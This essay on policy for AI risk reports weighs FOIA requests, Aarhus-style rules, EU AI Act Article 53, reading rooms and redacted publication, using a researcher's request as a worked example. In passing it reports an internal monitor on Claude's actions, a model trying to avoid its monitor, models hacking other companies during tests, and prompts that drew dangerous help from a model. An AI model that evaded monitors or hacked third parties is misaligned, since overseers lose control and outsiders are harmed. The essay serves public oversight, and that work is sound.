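Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants to be publicly accountable, but that some safety information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as details about computing power and training. Anthropic therefore gives outside evaluators deep access and lets them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. A METR team now has access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic has also brought in SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. The company says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess.

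The security argument for redaction is familiar from chemical plants, and it is strongest for passages that would help someone defeat a safeguard or build a weapon. A newer argument is that publishing evidence of how a company sped up its research could help rivals speed up theirs, increasing the danger the document describes. A company that only wanted to protect its lead would remove the same passages and could give the same reason, so readers cannot tell which motive led to a particular redaction.

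Mowshowitz, who is alarmed by METR's findings, would have preferred fewer redactions but thought them worth it if Anthropic would not otherwise have allowed the investigation. He also wants Congress to see the whole report and backs the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena the company. Unlike a request, a subpoena is a legal order that Anthropic could not simply decline.

In Britain, the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade wrote to Anthropic about the redactions on November 27, 2026, and requested the full report. In a reply a week later, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland refused to provide either the unredacted report or the omitted information. The letter accepts that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and calls the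 decision a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

The committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), replied the same day in a letter with the same title. He accepted that there was a case for withholding commercially sensitive material from publication, but argued that the company could still show it to a committee in confidence. He added that the company's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI developers were putting competition ahead of public safety.

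Byrne asked for a confidential copy by December 11 and was right to distinguish this from publication. The risk that other developers will copy a method is a reason not to post it online, but not a reason to withhold it from members of Parliament, who do not build AI models. The text could still leak, and Anthropic may doubt that a committee could protect it as well as METR has. That concern could justify limiting access to supervised reading or a briefing for a few members, but it is a weaker reason to refuse completely.

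## One request for a model's risk report, followed through the regimes

A biosecurity researcher at a Dutch university is advising the health ministry, which will decide in three months whether public laboratories may use a new AI model. The developer has published the model's risk report with some passages removed. She wants the missing passages on how much the model could help someone make a biological weapon and on how it behaved when the developer's own staff used it.

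The researcher is fictional, but reports like this one exist. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) rates the risk from novel chemical and biological weapons as low, with substantial uncertainty. It omits one appendix, and a footnote gives "public safety" as the only reason. The report discloses more about Anthropic's internal use of Claude. For more than 90% of employees, an automated monitor checked at least 10% of the code edits and commands that Claude produced. The monitor flagged about 10,000 actions a week, and in one test it caught 91% of 187 staged attacks.

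Her request covers four kinds of material:

- results of the biological tests, including how often the safeguards failed
- test methods, such as the prompts that got dangerous help out of the model
- incidents during internal use
- details of how the developer trains and monitors the model

This example assumes that the developer has given complete copies of the report to CAISI, the US government's AI tester, and to the EU's AI Office, because otherwise no public body would have anything to release.

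### What she would get

The Aarhus column applies the convention's rules on environmental information as if they covered AI. The reading-room column applies the rules for US chemical plants' accident plans to AI.

| | US Freedom of Information Act | Aarhus rules, if they covered AI | Article 53 of the EU AI Act | Supervised reading room | Publication with redactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May she ask? | Yes | Yes, without giving a reason | She has no right to; the AI Office and downstream providers do | Yes, with identification | She doesn't need to |
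| Who answers? | The agency with a copy | The authority with a copy | The developer, if it chooses | The public body that runs the room | The developer |
| By when? | 20 working days, or 30 in unusual circumstances | One month, or two for large and complex requests | No deadline for her; 14 days for a downstream provider | By appointment | At the model's release, or every three to six months for reports like Anthropic's |
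| What would she probably not see? | Methods, training details and most unpublished results | Methods, training details and some biological results | Nearly everything she wants | Methods | Methods, training details and some incidents |
| Can she appeal? | Yes, to the agency and then a court | Yes, to a court or another independent body | No; a downstream provider can complain to the Commission | Only if the law adds an appeal | No; in California the Attorney General can sue the developer |
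| Who else reads the result? | Nobody, unless she or the agency posts it | Nobody, unless she or the authority posts it | Nobody | Other visitors, and anyone who reads their notes | Everyone |

She would probably learn more about internal use than about biology. A rule like the one on emissions would stop an authority from withholding test results as commercial secrets. The authority could still refuse on security grounds, but those are strongest for the biological passages and would be harder to apply to a description of a model's attempt to avoid its monitor.

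Article 53 would hardly help her even if she worked with a company that builds laboratory software on the model. The company could ask the developer for more information, but the standard documentation form leaves out dangerous-capability tests. She could also ask the European Commission for its copy of the model report, but the Commission would probably refuse.

Because she could not take a copy away from the reading room, she might be allowed to see biological results there that no authority would put online. A published report reaches the ministry immediately, but it gives her only the text she started with and no way to get the rest. A right to request is therefore most useful to her as an addition to publication.

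She could also write to the developer, but a university researcher has much less leverage than a member of Congress, and even a congressional request can go partly unanswered. In August 2026, the Office of Rep. Casar asked Anthropic to release logs and answer questions about incidents in which its models had hacked other companies during tests. The office gave Anthropic two weeks, and the company replied on the last day. A follow-up letter (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026) lists questions the company had not fully answered, including whether anyone had warned it beforehand and how close a model came to obtaining funds.

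### How much reaches the public in time

A simple calculation helps to compare the routes:

Requests: chance that someone asks × chance of release × share left unredacted × chance of arriving in time

Publication: compliance × share left unredacted

Both give the share of a document's useful content that the public can read before the relevant decision is made. The inputs below are assumptions. "In time" means within the ministry's three months.

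| | Well-known report | Unannounced internal model | Favourable case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that someone asks | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Chance of release, at least in part | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Share left unredacted | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Chance of arriving in time | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.75 |
| Result for requests | 6% | 0.75% | 47% |
| Compliance with a duty to publish | 0.9 | No duty | 0.9 |
| Result for publication | 45% | 0% | 63% |

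There is data for some of these numbers. Law Street Media's *FOIAengine* counted well over 100 US requests about AI in part of one year, so a leading developer's report would probably attract at least one. According to the Department of Justice, 94% of the requests that agencies decided on their merits in fiscal 2025 led to at least a partial release, but only 47% of all closed requests did. The White House withheld all 30 remaining records on its AI review, so a 50% chance of release may be too high an estimate.

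Agencies closed 75% of complex requests within 100 days, but many of those were probably routine. A request that a developer contests would usually take longer, so the first two columns use 0.3. The share left unredacted is a guess, because the federal statistics do not show how much text agencies remove from partly released records.

For the well-known report, timing matters most. Guaranteeing that the answer arrives in time would raise the result from 6% to 20%. Guaranteeing release would raise it to 12%, as would ending redactions. Guaranteeing that somebody asks would add only 1.5 percentage points. For the unannounced model, the chance that someone asks matters most, because raising it to 100% would multiply the result by ten.

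Even if the researcher could get the unredacted text, requests would deliver only 12% of the well-known report in time. Publication does better as long as the public version contains more than about 13% of the useful content, though some documents may fall below that. Anthropic redacted the "majority" of key evidence from METR's November assessment, which could mean 51% or 95%.

Publication also depends heavily on enforcement. Only 16% of English parish councils had put their compulsory publication schemes online. If AI developers complied that rarely, publication would have an 8% chance of success, barely more than requests. Where there is no duty to publish, as with many internal models, even a request with a 0.75% chance of success is an improvement.

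The calculation undervalues late documents by counting them as worthless. A report that arrives two years late can still help a court decide whether a developer was negligent. The calculation also gives all useful content equal weight, although one sentence on whether a model has crossed a danger threshold could help the ministry more than a hundred pages of background.

### How many models appear during the wait

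OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, GPT-5.2 in December, and GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. The last column is based on a slightly slower pace of one new model every two months.

| Document | Legal deadline | Actual wait | New models in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The White House's AI review framework | 20 to 30 working days | 12 weeks, ending in a refusal | 1 |
| Clinical study reports and other files from the European Medicines Agency | 15 to 30 working days | Median of 43 weeks | 5 |
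| X's risk report from the European Commission | 15 to 30 working days | No document after 31 months | 15 |
| Glyphosate studies from the European Food Safety Authority | 15 to 30 working days | About five years until the court ruling | 30 |
| A transparency report under California's SB 53 | The model's release | None, if the developer complies | 0 |

If holders met the legal deadlines, requests would work reasonably well for AI, since even 30 working days is shorter than the assumed gap between models. But the waits in these disputes were much longer. One US official said in a survey that their agency tells requesters in its standard letter to expect a 12-month wait. At the assumed pace, a developer would have released six more models by then.

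Safety frameworks change even faster. Anthropic revised its policy four times between February 24 and July 8, 2026, about once every five weeks. Published reports can also be slightly out of date. Anthropic's August report described the situation on July 15, the earliest date its policy allowed for a report published on August 14. Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that such a gap would have seemed fine a year earlier but now felt long.

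### What each design choice would change

The next table changes the inputs for the well-known report, except in the row on the register. The new values are again assumptions.

| Design choice | Assumed change | Requests | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public register of documents | Someone asks about an unannounced model: 0.1 to 0.8 | 0.75% to 6% | No change |
| Deadline tied to deployment | Arrives in time: 0.3 to 0.9 | 6% to 18% | No change |
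| Reasons for each redaction, or an independent reviewer | Left unredacted: 0.5 to 0.6 | 6% to 7% | 45% to 54% |
| Facts that nobody may withhold | Release: 0.5 to 0.9; left unredacted: 0.5 to 0.7 | 6% to 15% | 45% to 63% |
| Posting every answer | Requester shares the text: 0.5 to 1 | 3% to 6% | No change |

The last row includes the chance that the requester passes the document on, which the basic calculation leaves out. Legislators would need two ambitious reforms, a firm deadline and a list of facts that nobody may withhold, to raise the result for requests to 45%, about the same as for ordinary publication.

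### Finding the document and deciding who may ask

A register would list each risk document's type, date and length, even if the text stayed secret. Keeping it would take little work, since a developer writes only a few such documents a year. Anthropic's February report contains something similar, an inventory of the company's models by category. The inventory includes models that only Anthropic's staff use, and Claude Gov, a version for national security customers whose use the company did not monitor.

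Developers could object that listing an unannounced model would alert rivals and thieves to something worth stealing. The register could avoid this by leaving out the model's name and abilities. A company could keep a document off the register by not writing it, so a register works best alongside a duty to assess internal models.

Deciding who may request the report is harder. If anyone may, officials have to redact it for the most dangerous person who might ask. Restricting requests to a few people would let those people see more. Under Kolt and colleagues' tiered scheme, for example, independent experts would receive the results of tests on whether a model can explain how to obtain or make a dangerous pathogen, but not a list of the biological data used in training.

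The Dutch researcher would get most of what she wants under that scheme, if it admitted her. Kolt and colleagues want experts to have expertise relevant to the risk, skill at finding vulnerabilities and highly effective information security, which a small university group may not be able to afford. Governments would have to pay for vetting and secure systems. The main drawback is that whoever chooses the readers can exclude critics, and the public would still depend on what those readers are allowed to repeat. A sensible compromise is to let anyone request the redacted text and let vetted experts apply for the rest.

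### Deadlines and posted answers

California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice tie the deadlines for some documents to a model's release. Those deadlines never apply to a model that the company keeps internal. Anthropic's policy partly fills this gap by requiring a separate analysis within 30 days after the company determines that an internal model poses significantly greater misalignment or automated-research risks than the models it has already analysed publicly. A law could copy this requirement, but it should also specify when the company must make the determination, because otherwise a developer could put off the analysis by delaying that decision.

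Safety staff would have to finish the document while they are also preparing a launch. A rushed report may be thin, and an official who runs out of time may black out nearly everything. Accepting an interim version first, as the EU code does, would reduce the pressure.

Posting every answer takes little extra work once officials have reviewed a document, and the 30-day delay that POGO proposed would largely satisfy journalists who fear losing a scoop. In the Dutch case, posting would also help other ministries that are considering the same model.

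### Limits on redaction

SB 53 and Anthropic's policy both require some explanation of redactions, but that explanation can contain little detail. The footnote in the February report gives "public safety" as the ground, which leaves the researcher unable to tell whether the appendix covers a pathogen, a weakness in the safeguards or something else. A useful rule would require companies to state the subject and length of the redacted text and the kind of harm that publication could cause. Writing this for a 186-page report might take days. A precise explanation can also reveal what the redaction was meant to hide, as METR found. In those cases, an official or reviewer who has read the full text could approve a vaguer explanation.

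A list of facts that nobody may withhold would do more. It could include the overall risk rating, how close the model is to each danger threshold, how often safeguards fail, how much internal use the company monitors, and a short description of every serious incident. Anthropic already publishes several of these. In August, the list would have required Anthropic to publish the less certain estimate of its research speed-up, which Brinsa reports appeared only in the private version. It would also have covered the incident cut from that report. According to The Next Web, Claude judged that incident among the most informative about the model's alignment.

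Kolt and colleagues raise the most serious difficulty, which is that developers may test less rigorously if they have to disclose the results. They suggest protecting developers from legal liability for what they report, but that could also protect negligent ones. A better answer is to make the tests compulsory and have developers register them in advance. Disclosing safeguard failure rates could also help an attacker choose the weakest model. Developers could publish a range instead of the exact rate, as US chemical suppliers do when a concentration is secret.

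An independent reviewer can check redactions that the public cannot. Kolt and colleagues propose auditors approved by regulators. By Bot Mutiny's figures, METR's November assessment took a little over half a working year for one person, so ten reviews of that size would take about six people a full year. Checking only the redactions would take much less time.

External review can be slow. Anthropic's policy asks reviewers to comment within 30 days of receiving a report, but METR's review of the August report appeared 83 days after the report, which SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) dates to August 14. Some of the delay was probably because METR was also carrying out a much larger investigation. Claude reviewed the same report in 24 minutes and made criticisms that Anthropic accepted as fair, but Claude is Anthropic's own model and can't replace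 an outside reviewer.

A reviewer that depends on the company for access may also be too accommodating. METR (2025) found the redactions in an earlier Anthropic report justified on balance, much as it did with the next one, and readers cannot tell whether it was being lenient. A regulator should therefore choose the reviewer and guarantee its access. Reviewers could also state in every review whether undisclosed redactions had mattered to their conclusions, as METR did in its pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

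### Requests written by AI

Anyone can now use a chatbot to write hundreds of requests. The FOIA Advisory Committee's *2024-2026 Volume and Frequency Subcommittee Final Report and Recommendations* (2026) includes a survey of 193 current and recent federal staff who handle requests. Of those surveyed, 46% said they had received requests written by AI, 4% said they had not, and half did not know. Most of those who had received them estimated that these made up 10% or less of the requests they received. A few described bursts of 50 to 100 requests within minutes.

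The survey is reasonable evidence that such requests exist, but only weak evidence of how many there are. Staff mostly judged requests by their odd wording, formatting and speed, and older software can also produce form letters in bulk. The freedom of information blog foimonkey built a detector for AI-written text and ran it on more than a million British requests. But most of the AI-written examples used to train the detector came from GPT-4o, so it could miss text from newer models.

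People can also file requests on a large scale without AI. The Columbia Journalism Review describes a right-wing media network, Metric Media, that filed thousands of requests on subjects such as voter rolls and school curricula.

Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *AI and FOIA* warns that AI-written requests could overwhelm agencies and delay answers that the public needs. In the calculation, a flood of requests makes it certain that someone asks, but if it also halves the chance of a timely answer, the result for the well-known report falls from 6% to under 4%. US agencies spent about $400 per closed request in fiscal 2025 and recovered less than half a percent of their costs in fees, so the sender of a flood pays almost nothing. Publication avoids this problem because downloads don't add to anyone's workload.

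Some of the surveyed staff wanted to ban AI-written requests, make senders prove they are human, or limit how many each person can send. A ban would be unfair to people who use a chatbot because they write poorly or don't know the law, and officials could not reliably enforce it. A limit per person is more workable, although an organization could spread its requests among many names. The subcommittee recommended that agencies check whether they have enough staff and technology for the workload.

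Agencies can use AI too. GovExec (2026) quotes the head of a company that sells AI to governments, who wants to "fight AI with AI a little bit" by having software search for records and suggest redactions for a person to check. Adam Marshall, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, considers AI low-risk for acknowledging requests and removing duplicates, but much riskier for the core decisions. He proposes testing whether a tool speeds up answers. Wrong decisions are especially risky with AI risk reports, because a missed redaction could release instructions for a weapon.

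An agency can handle a large number of requests for one risk report fairly easily if it posts its first answer and sends everyone else a link. Thousands of slightly different requests for emails and test records would be much harder, since each could need its own search. The agency could group similar requests and process urgent ones separately, but it would still need people who understand the documents. The Treasury, one of the four agencies that Protect Democracy asked for the AI review rules, lost 39% of its freedom-of-information staff in a year.
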